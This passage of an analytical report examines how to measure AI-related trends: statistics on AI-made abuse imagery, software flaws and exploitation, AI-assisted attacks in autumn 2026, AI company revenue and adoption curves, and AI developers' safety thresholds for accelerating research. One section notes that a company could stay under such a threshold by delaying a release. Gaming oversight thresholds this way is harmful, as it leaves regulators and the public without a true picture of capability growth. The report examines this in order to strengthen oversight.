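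The choice of dates also affects how fast the growth looks. In mid-2025, The Japan Times reported a 400 per cent surge because the IWF had found AI-made material on 210 webpages in six months, up from 42 a year earlier. If the IWF's annual reports also count webpages, the half-yearly figures from early 2024 to late 2025 were 42, 151, 210 and 281, so most of the surge had happened by the end of 2024 and growth then slowed.

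Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 12,600. That would be 2.8 times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total, because 2025 was a low year for stills.

Reports from children also point to this rise. Children can ask a service called Report Remove to take down sexual images of themselves. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 of the reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the pace has about doubled. Some of the fakes may not involve AI, and more children may have heard of the service. But the count doesn't depend on where the IWF's analysts choose to search.

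### Software flaws and exploitation

Researchers and companies record each newly published software flaw in a public list, where it gets an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

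Publication of flaws also sped up during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, shows 57,883 in the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. CVE.ICU's mid-November total implies about 16,000 a month from September. In a mid-year forecast quoted in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), the industry body FIRST expected about 66,000 for the whole year.

A published flaw was usually in the software long before anyone found it, so these numbers mostly measure how much people are searching for flaws. AI is one reason for the increase, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing backlogs and researchers examining open-source projects that few people had checked before. Zero Day Clock adds that more organisations can now issue identifiers, and YesWeHack's *CVE surge* points to European laws that require disclosure. No single company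 dominates these figures the way Amazon dominated NCMEC's. VulnCheck attributes only 442 flaws, about 0.5 per cent, to Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its models.

VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so when the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of the flaws in the 2025 total and about 1,400 of those in the 2026 total. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November.

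Other counts of exploited flaws grew less:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 so far | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws in several merged catalogues, per month | 71 | 84 (to August) | 1.2 |
| Exploited flaws on the US government's list | 224 | 324 (to 27 November) | 1.4 |
| All Microsoft flaws | about 1,180 | 5,552 | 4.7 |
| Microsoft flaws marked as exploited | 23 | 21 | 0.9 |

The first row comes from Zero Day Clock, the second from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) and the last two from KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026). The exploited share of Microsoft's flaws fell from about 1.9 to 0.4 per cent, as would happen if attackers had no use for most of the extra flaws.

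Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In August a VulnCheck researcher said the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing year over year, according to Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026). Zero Day Clock's merged catalogues, which include VulnCheck's, listed 674 exploited flaws by the end of that month. If VulnCheck's count of 1,363 follows the same rules, nearly 700 were added in the next two and a half months, and the pace rose from 84 a month to about 280.

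But the counting rules may differ, since VulnCheck has used at least two definitions that give very different baselines. It counted 422 flaws that were both published and exploited in 2025, as Miravi notes in *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. The merged catalogues, which also include older flaws whose exploitation had only just been detected, list 852 for that year. Against these baselines, 1,363 is a 3.2-fold or a 1.6-fold rise. Zero Day Clock declines to divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because letting more organizations issue identifiers raised only the number of published flaws.

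Counts of exploited flaws also depend on search effort. In November 2026, VulnCheck published many of the more than 100 new flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, and VulnCheck added all eight to its catalogue. None was on the US government's list. The attacks were real, but VulnCheck detected them because it had set up decoys for flaws it had just published. A firm that does this more often will raise both the number of published flaws and the number of exploited ones, so the share of published flaws that are exploited can stay stable while both numbers grow.

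The newest flaws also make the share look too low. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days. About 40 per cent of the year's flaws came out less than 80 days before VulnCheck's November count, so attackers had not yet exploited many of the ones they eventually will. Zero Day Clock avoids this problem in one of its charts by counting only attacks in the first 90 days after each flaw's publication.

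Attackers do seem to be getting faster. The median age of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But this too is partly a side effect of the growth in newly published flaws. Suppose attackers' habits don't change, so that each flaw they will eventually exploit has the same chance of being exploited every day, and half are exploited within 120 days of publication. If the number of flaws published grows by 50 per cent a year, roughly the pace in early 2026, a larger share of the flaws available to attack will be recent. The median age of exploited flaws would then drop to about 100 days, which accounts for half of the reported fall.

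Other firms report much shorter times. Recorded Future puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72, according to Carrier Management (2026). Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). An average of one day and a median of 80 days don't describe the same set of flaws, so an analyst can compare each series only with its own earlier figures.

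None of these figures measures harm. An exploited flaw adds one to the count whether attackers use it against a single decoy or against all the estimated 100,000 medical providers that rely on OpenEMR. The count also leaves out how quickly users install the fix and what attackers steal or break. Harm could fall even while the number of published flaws hits a record, if defenders find and repair most flaws before anyone attacks them.

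### The attacks of autumn 2026

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

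Chance can't explain the Japanese figures. At the spring rate, the regulator would receive at most about 105 reports in 16 days. Breach reports come in clusters, because one attack on a shared supplier can force all its customers to report. But even if every breach led to ten reports, the regulator would have seen 83 breaches when it expected about 11. Only a very large cluster could account for the difference, such as one supplier with 700 affected customers. The regulator could check this by grouping the reports by supplier.

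However, the figures don't show when the rise began. The monthly pace increased about eightfold from spring to October, which could be a sudden jump on 1 October or steady doubling every two months since April. Monthly totals for the summer would show which it was. The British statement dates the rise more clearly but gives no figure for its size, describing it only as "a marked rise".

The two sources are reasonably independent. Japan's figures come from organisations that discovered and reported a breach, while the British agency draws on its own investigations and intelligence. They could still influence each other, because publicity about AI attacks prompts companies everywhere to check their systems, and agencies share warnings. More checking would uncover breaches that began months earlier, so if it caused the rise, the delay between breaches and their reports should have grown.

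Reporting rules did change in the same month. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products from 11 September 2026. That could increase the number of exploited flaws in public catalogues and contribute to the possible jump after August. But the Act doesn't require Japanese organisations to report breaches to their own regulator, so it is a poor explanation for the 830 reports.

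The evidence that attacks rose is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the rise. After a breach, investigators often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote the commands. The British agency does offer a plausible mechanism. It says attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. It also says the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but of the same kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

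This account also fits the flat number of exploited Microsoft flaws. If AI mainly lets attackers try familiar methods on more targets, the number of victims can multiply while the number of newly exploited flaws hardly changes. A common cause is therefore likely but not established, because an unrelated criminal campaign against Japanese companies could have produced the same two reports.

### Threat reports from AI companies

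AI companies can see misuse that nobody else can, because it happens on their own systems. Several publish threat reports that describe how users attempted fraud, hacking or propaganda, and which accounts the company banned. These reports help show what attackers try, but they rarely form a consistent series that could be used to measure growth in misuse.

For its case studies, a company picks cases that are new, well documented and safe to publish, and it seldom says how many others it investigated. If one report has ten cases and the next has 20, the company may only have hired more investigators. Companies may also stop reporting a type of misuse once it becomes routine and no longer seems worth describing.

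Ban totals can rise even when the number of offenders stays the same. Suppose 100 persistent offenders each open a new account as soon as they lose the old one. If the company takes 30 days to catch an account, it bans about 100 a month. If better detection cuts this to 10 days, the company bans about 300 a month. The total can also rise because the company widens its rules or bans thousands of linked accounts that belong to one person.

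The number of bans can also fall while misuse grows. The attackers the British agency described partly used open models, which people can run on their own computers. Companies cannot ban anyone from doing this, so their ban totals will drop if more attackers switch to open models.

A random sample would be far more useful. Suppose a company checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations every month, under rules that don't change, and finds that 20 involve attempts at hacking or fraud. Chance would typically move that number by four or five. If it rose to 40 the next month, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors, enough to detect the doubling. The company would also have to publish the total number of conversations, so that outsiders could distinguish growth in use from a higher rate of misuse. This method wouldn't work for the rarest and most dangerous attempts, because a sample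 of that size would almost never contain them.

### Checks on an apparent rise

The most direct check is to hold search effort constant. NCMEC could publish a second total covering only companies that used the same detection tools in both years. The IWF could search a fixed list of sites for a fixed number of hours each month, and VulnCheck could keep one set of decoys unchanged while it adds others. An organisation that replaces a detection tool can run the old and new tools together for a few months to link their counts.

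If search effort has already changed, the share of reports that investigators confirm can help explain a rise in reports. Extra searching usually reaches weaker cases, so the share falls. For example, if reports double from 1,000 to 2,000 but confirmed cases rise only from 500 to 600, most of the increase comes from extra searching. Amazon's confirmation rate of 0.4 per cent would have exposed the problem immediately if anyone had published it alongside the total. Some supposed evidence fails even simpler checks. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the most common reason VulnCheck's staff reject a public "exploit" is that it contains no exploit code.

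A rise in reported cases may not reflect a real rise in misuse, even if the share confirmed stays stable. A company that scans twice as many files of the same kind will find twice as many cases and confirm the same share of them. Companies therefore also need to publish confirmed cases per file scanned, which stays level if only the amount of scanning has changed.

Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if they gather their data separately. Loupia and Cornelißen both report more than 100,000 flaws, but both rely on VulnCheck, so they count as one source. CVE.ICU does add support for their figure, although it counts the same public records and would share any distortion in them. The best second source is one whose errors would have different causes. Insurance claims would be a good second source for the autumn attacks, because insurers record what a breach cost whether or not anyone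 was looking for AI involvement.

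## Adoption and revenue curves

Adoption figures measure exposure, which analysts need to turn a count of incidents into a rate. They also show how fast society has to adapt. If a regulator needs three years to train inspectors for AI in hospitals and hospitals adopt it in two, the inspectors will arrive too late. Analysts measure exposure from past use, but governments need a forecast to plan for adaptation, and that forecast depends on the shape of the adoption curve.

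### Logistic and Bass curves

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as potential users run out. The simplest description of this is the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any time is r(1 − y/K), so it starts close to r, falls to half of r at the midpoint and approaches zero near the ceiling.

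The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a more detailed model in 1969. It separates people who adopt a product independently from those who copy others:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, p is the rate of independent adoption and q is the strength of copying. If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.4, new adoptions peak after about six years, when F is 46 per cent.

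On both curves, percentage growth falls from the start. So if adoption accelerates on a logarithmic scale, it can't be following a single curve of either kind. A better product may have started a second wave, for example, or a survey may have changed its question.

### Why turning points are hard to forecast

Early data provide very little information about where adoption will level off. In the table, 1 per cent of businesses use a product at first, and that share initially doubles about once a year.

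| Year | Exponential growth | Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Logistic, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% | 28% |
| 8 | impossible | 72% | 42% |

After three years, a survey with a margin of error of one percentage point couldn't reliably separate the three curves. An analyst would also have to estimate the early growth rate from the same data, which would make the curves even harder to tell apart.

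Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spanish data up to 29 March, about two weeks into the country's lockdown. In the model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infections eventually fall only if

R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

where R₀ is the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic. Above that threshold, infections slow down and then settle into slower exponential growth, which continues until the virus runs short of people to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend doesn't show that a peak is coming.

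The model matched the past data well, but its 95 per cent range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave only a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, but cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March.

Perfect data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data, using settings under which the lockdown raises the doubling time from 1.7 days to about 31 days but doesn't stop growth. A model fitted to the early part of these data still produced widely different forecasts, because small differences in the estimated rates compound over time.

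They also criticise forecasts based on logistic curves, which assume that every slowdown leads to a ceiling. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to slowing AI adoption will always predict a ceiling. The same thing happened when an S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons predicted a plateau that never appeared.

### How a changing mix produces acceleration

A total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. This happens, for example, when one series grows 3.5-fold every year and another grows tenfold.

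| Year | A | B | Total | Growth of total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold | 24% |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold | 48% |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold | 72% |

Each year's growth is the average of 3.5 and 10, weighted by the size of each series at the start of the year. In the first year, that is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 4.15. As B's share of the total increases, overall growth approaches tenfold.

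When two parts of a total grow at steady but different rates, the total's growth rate rises because the faster-growing part makes up more and more of it. The total's growth rate can rise even while both parts are slowing down, if the faster one gains share quickly enough. An analyst can check for this by calculating how much the total would have grown if each part had kept its earlier growth rate, then comparing that with the actual figure.

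### AI company revenue

In spring 2026, Todd noticed this pattern in the revenue of leading AI companies (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep up that pace once it was the larger company, or slow to OpenAI's.

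*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) extended the comparison to August using run rates, which scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion in 2025, then to $105 billion by August 2026, a pace equivalent to 7.5-fold growth per year.

The changing mix of the two companies' revenue explains only about a quarter of that acceleration. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, which implies that OpenAI's grew from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion. If both had kept their 2025 growth rates, their combined run rate would have grown about 5.2-fold a year in the first months of 2026. The actual rate was 7.5-fold, and most of the difference came from Anthropic. Its run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, which is roughly 30-fold growth a year, while OpenAI's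 growth slowed to just under threefold a year.

Growth has since slowed sharply:

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate | Combined growth, annual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn to $9bn | about $5.5bn to $21bn | 4.6-fold |
| January–August 2026 | $9bn to $65bn | about $21bn to $40bn | 7.5-fold |
| August–October 2026 | $65bn to $81bn | about $40bn to $50bn | two- to threefold |

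Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $81 billion for 31 October in its filing for a stock market listing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose about 14 per cent in October. Even at that pace, it would grow only about fivefold in a year. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

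Anthropic's accounts confirm that its revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. So Anthropic did not keep growing tenfold a year, which answers Todd's question.

Slower growth doesn't necessarily mean revenue is near a ceiling. Before the 2026 surge, Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might already be slowing, because its revenue had grown sevenfold a year since July 2025, down from tenfold. Revenue then more than tripled in one quarter. Forecasts still vary widely. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor newsletter, projects revenue next year of about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the company's filing.

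You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused the surge by becoming good enough for a much wider range of work in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If each advance starts its own S-curve, future growth depends on how many more such advances there are.

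Revenue is also an imperfect measure of use. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47. The company also had to buy expensive computing power at short notice, so a shortage of supply may have held back growth. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't fully comparable either, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. This gives Anthropic too much weight in the combined total.

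Run rates are especially sensitive to short-term changes. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, so one busy month can raise its run rate considerably. The number of users can also grow while revenue stalls. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users on 2 December, while its revenue was flat.

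### The Census survey and its changing question

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It has changed the question twice in a year, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

| What the survey asks about | Period | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | Early 2024 to September 2025 | 4.6% to 10% |
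| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any function | 5 October to 1 November 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The figures under the first wording come from EIG, a think tank, and the rest from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An analyst who joined the first two series would see adoption rise by 73 per cent in about two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that use AI for marketing, administration and other work that the old question left out.

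Nobody can reliably convert the old figures to the new definition. In European surveys, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages about five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed used this ratio to estimate that 34 per cent of American firms used AI in early 2025, but the new question found only 17 per cent that November. A Census economist had opposed the change because it would end the record of growth since 2023, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The bureau could have linked the two series by asking some businesses the old question and others the new one for a few months.

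The change also made it impossible to tell whether an apparent slowdown was real. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 per cent. The question changed two months later. Under the new wording, use among these companies rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 41 per cent in October, so any decline was temporary.

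Adoption sped up during 2026, even with the survey wording held constant. Among the 24 surveys that used the second wording, adoption rose by 5.9 percentage points a year across the first 12, which ran to mid-April, and by 11.2 across the last 12. Growth also rose on a logarithmic scale, from about 38 to 66 per cent a year. The difference is about three standard errors if the surveys' errors are independent, but less than a year of data can't rule out a seasonal pattern.

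Businesses' expectations support this finding. In surveys from December to May, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October, 24.6 per cent were using it, more than firms had expected in any of those surveys. In early 2025, by contrast, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that many were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

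But the recent pace isn't unusually fast compared with the old series, which grew 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Growth may simply have dipped over the winter and recovered.

The acceleration still matters for planning. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, half of American businesses would use AI by about mid-2028 at the recent pace, or by about August 2029 at the earlier one. If the ceiling is lower, both dates are too early.

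The third wording, which follows a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", has had little visible effect so far. The first two results under it were 0.6 and 0.2 points below the previous trend, both close to the usual scatter. Still, an analyst who didn't know about the change would have seen the first fall since July.

### Other measures of adoption

Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that surveys of different groups give very different levels of adoption. Ramp, which handles business spending, found that 55.9 per cent of the firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers aren't typical of all businesses, and its data don't include free tools. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly use AI, but more than a third of those organisations had revenue above $1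 billion.

| Series | Latest figure | Has growth sped up? |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI (Census) | 25.0%, November 2026 | Yes, since spring 2026 |
| US businesses paying for AI (Ramp) | 55.9%, September 2026 | No, a steady rise |
| Americans using generative AI at work | about 41%, November 2025 | Yes, in the latest quarter |
| Anthropic's run rate | $81 billion, October 2026 | Yes in early 2026, then slowed |
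| OpenAI's run rate | $50 billion, November 2026 | No, flat since September |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the payments data as rising steadily, and the figure for workers comes from Allen. McKinsey's measure is already close to 100 per cent, so it can't show much future acceleration.

### Adoption as a risk signal

The number of users is a poor measure of how much they use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Use could therefore grow many times over without any new firms adopting AI.

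Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic's quarterly revenue and its number of customers paying at least $100,000 both rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by less than half over roughly the same period. Counting every firm equally also understates AI's reach, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

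For accidents involving AI agents, the relevant exposure also depends on what the agents can do without approval and which systems they can reach. The next table uses invented numbers.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 |
| Hours per user each week | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Agent actions per hour | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Share of actions that nobody approves | 10% | 20% | 2 |
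| Share of those that affect critical systems | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Unapproved actions on critical systems each week | 10,000 | 234,000 | 23 |

A survey of users would show growth of 30 per cent, even though the most dangerous kind of use had grown 23-fold. That kind of use could also fall while adoption rose, if companies began to require approval for more actions.

The choice of denominator can determine whether AI seems to be getting safer. The monthly number of new entries in the AI Incident Database rose about 1.8-fold in the year to autumn 2026. That was faster than the growth in American businesses using AI but slower than the growth in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, so incidents rose per business using AI but fell per dollar of either company's revenue. Neither denominator suits the whole database, because much of it consists of deepfakes, whose makers need not be businesses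 or paying customers.

A better approach is to match each harm to its own kind of exposure. For chatbots that encourage self-harm, this could be the number of conversations about self-harm, and for agents that delete files, the number of actions they take without approval. For the most serious accidents, governments could ask hospitals, banks and power companies every quarter how many of their working systems an AI agent can change without a person's approval. The Census survey doesn't measure this because it counts a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements the same as a power company that lets an agent control its equipment.

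## Setting thresholds on a rate of change

An analyst can report that progress at an AI company is 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before. But if the company has a safety rule that applies once the rate of progress doubles, it has to decide whether that has happened. Three leading developers have such thresholds, and in autumn 2026 people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own.

### The companies' thresholds

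*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes the three companies' policies as they stood in mid-2026. Anthropic has since revised its threshold, and Cotra summarises the new version, which took effect in July.

| Policy | Speed required | Compared with | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twofold | The pace expected without significant AI contributions | Plausibly a substantial cause |
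| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twofold | The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Plausibly the cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fivefold, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The cause |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | The cause |

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity does not by itself meet this definition. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much training compute and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A doubled rate would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

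The July revision changed the baseline. Suppose hiring and extra computing power alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast as in the past, and AI raises that to 2.1 times. Progress is then more than twice as fast as in the past, but only 1.75 times as fast as it would be today without AI. That would cross the July threshold but not the April one, if the April one is read literally.

OpenAI's threshold is based on the time between model generations. Its example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If the pace doubled, a generation would take about ten weeks and the threshold would not be met. OpenAI doesn't define the size of a generational improvement or the length of "several months".

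Google DeepMind gives no number for what counts as a substantial speed-up. It could reasonably call a 1.5-fold speed-up substantial or insubstantial, so nobody outside the company can check whether it has applied the threshold correctly.

### A common rule

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum that would fit all three policies. Progress must run at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline for at least three months. The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a company's newest frontier model, n, and an earlier one, n − k, the rate is

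r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ)/(tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

where C is a model's score and t is its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate r₀ and the two models came out at least three months apart. If the previous frontier model is more recent than that, the analyst goes back to an earlier one.

The paper's appendix compares how much extra progress the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds allow:

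Extra progress = (speed-up − 1) × duration

Doubling the rate of progress for 12 months puts the company 12 months ahead of its old trend (1 × 12), and so does progressing at five times the old rate for three months (4 × 3). The comparison assumes that "several months" means three, and that progress in 2024 was no faster than the average since 2018. The second assumption is doubtful, because the public index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before it.

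Two thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress and still be met in different cases. If a company speeds up fivefold for three months and then returns to its old pace, it makes 24 months' progress in a year (15 + 9), which also counts as a doubling under Anthropic's definition. But a company that runs at twice its old pace for ten years gains ten extra years of progress without ever meeting the common rule. The paper presents the rule as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted, and companies could set stricter thresholds.

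### Why the baseline must be fixed

A company that always compares its current pace with last year's can miss a large but gradual acceleration. For example, progress might start at 15.5 points a year, and its pace might grow by 50% each year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | – | – |
| 1 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
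| 3 | 52 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Measured against the year before, the speed-up never exceeds 1.5. Measured against year 0, it passes 5 in the fourth year.

The baseline should cover a fixed period, but its value may have to change. When researchers add benchmarks to the index or re-estimate the difficulty of old ones, the scores of past models can change. The analyst then has to recalculate the baseline from the same models on the new scale.

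A company's own record can also be an unfair baseline. If two companies had old rates of 10 and 20 points a year and both now improve by 60, their ratios would be 6 and 3, and only the company that used to be slower would cross the threshold. A company founded in 2025 would have no baseline. The paper suggests using an industry-wide baseline instead, which would avoid both problems.

### Release dates, baselines and benchmarks

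*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies its rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161. Opus 4.6 had scored 152 only two months earlier, so the comparison is with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. The baseline is the rate of increase from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The first two rows of the table are the paper's own results, and the other two rows each change one assumption.

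| Calculation | Days between models | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule as written | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Compared with Opus 4.6 instead | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Mythos Preview dated from its first use by staff | 92 | 63.5 | 3.9 |
| Baseline of 8 points a year | 134 | 43.6 | 5.4 |

The last row uses the industry's approximate pace on the public index before April 2024. Mythos Preview crosses the threshold with that baseline if a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on the public index. The choice of baseline period can therefore matter almost as much as the choice between a twofold and a fivefold threshold. Anthropic's July wording limits this choice by requiring the baseline to be the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

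The third row shows the effect of release timing. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview 42 days before the company published the model's system card. If Opus 4.5 had also been available to them 42 days before its release, the gap would return to 134 days and the ratio to 2.7. A delay matters only if it differs between the two models. In the paper, the preferred date is therefore when a model became available internally, but companies don't always publish that date.

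A company could also stay under the threshold by delaying a release. If a model gains 20 points in three months, the rate is 80 points a year, or 5.2 times a baseline of 15.5. If the company holds the finished model for another month, the measured ratio drops to 3.9. For this reason, the paper suggests that outside auditors may need to measure capabilities before release.

Unreleased models can change the estimate even if nobody deliberately delays anything. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported that by 23 September it thought the model a substantial step above the previous one on tasks with checkable answers. The model was released 47 days later, on 9 November, so an analyst who relied on release dates would have had no sign of that step until then.

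The choice of benchmarks is harder to audit. The proposal recommends the public index, but its test of Mythos Preview relies on Anthropic's version, which uses different benchmarks. The paper cites evidence that the slope of the public index doesn't depend much on which benchmarks it includes. This evidence is less reassuring for a rule that compares only two models, because a few hard benchmarks can determine the newest model's score.

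Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use during a test and on the software that lets it act as an agent. If better software helps only new models, testing with old software understates the acceleration and makes the rule less likely to raise an alarm. If the better software also helps old models, the analyst has to retest the models that set the baseline.

### The precision of two scores

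Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 1.75 points, the errors are independent, and the baseline is exactly 15.5 points a year. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 × 1.75, or about 2.5 points. If the scores are three months apart, the standard error of the annual rate is 9.9 points, so the standard error of the ratio is 9.9/15.5, or about 0.64.

A measured fivefold speed-up is more than six standard errors above a ratio of 1 (no change), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a measured doubling is only 1.6 standard errors above 1, too few to rule out no change at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

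The rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it would miss a true fivefold speed-up half the time, because random error is as likely to put the measured ratio below 5 as above it. An alarm level of 4 would detect a true fivefold speed-up 94 per cent of the time, and would still almost never give an alarm at the ordinary pace or after a doubling.

Longer gaps make a doubling much easier to detect:

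| Time between the two models | Standard error of the ratio | How far a doubling is from no change |
|---|---|---|
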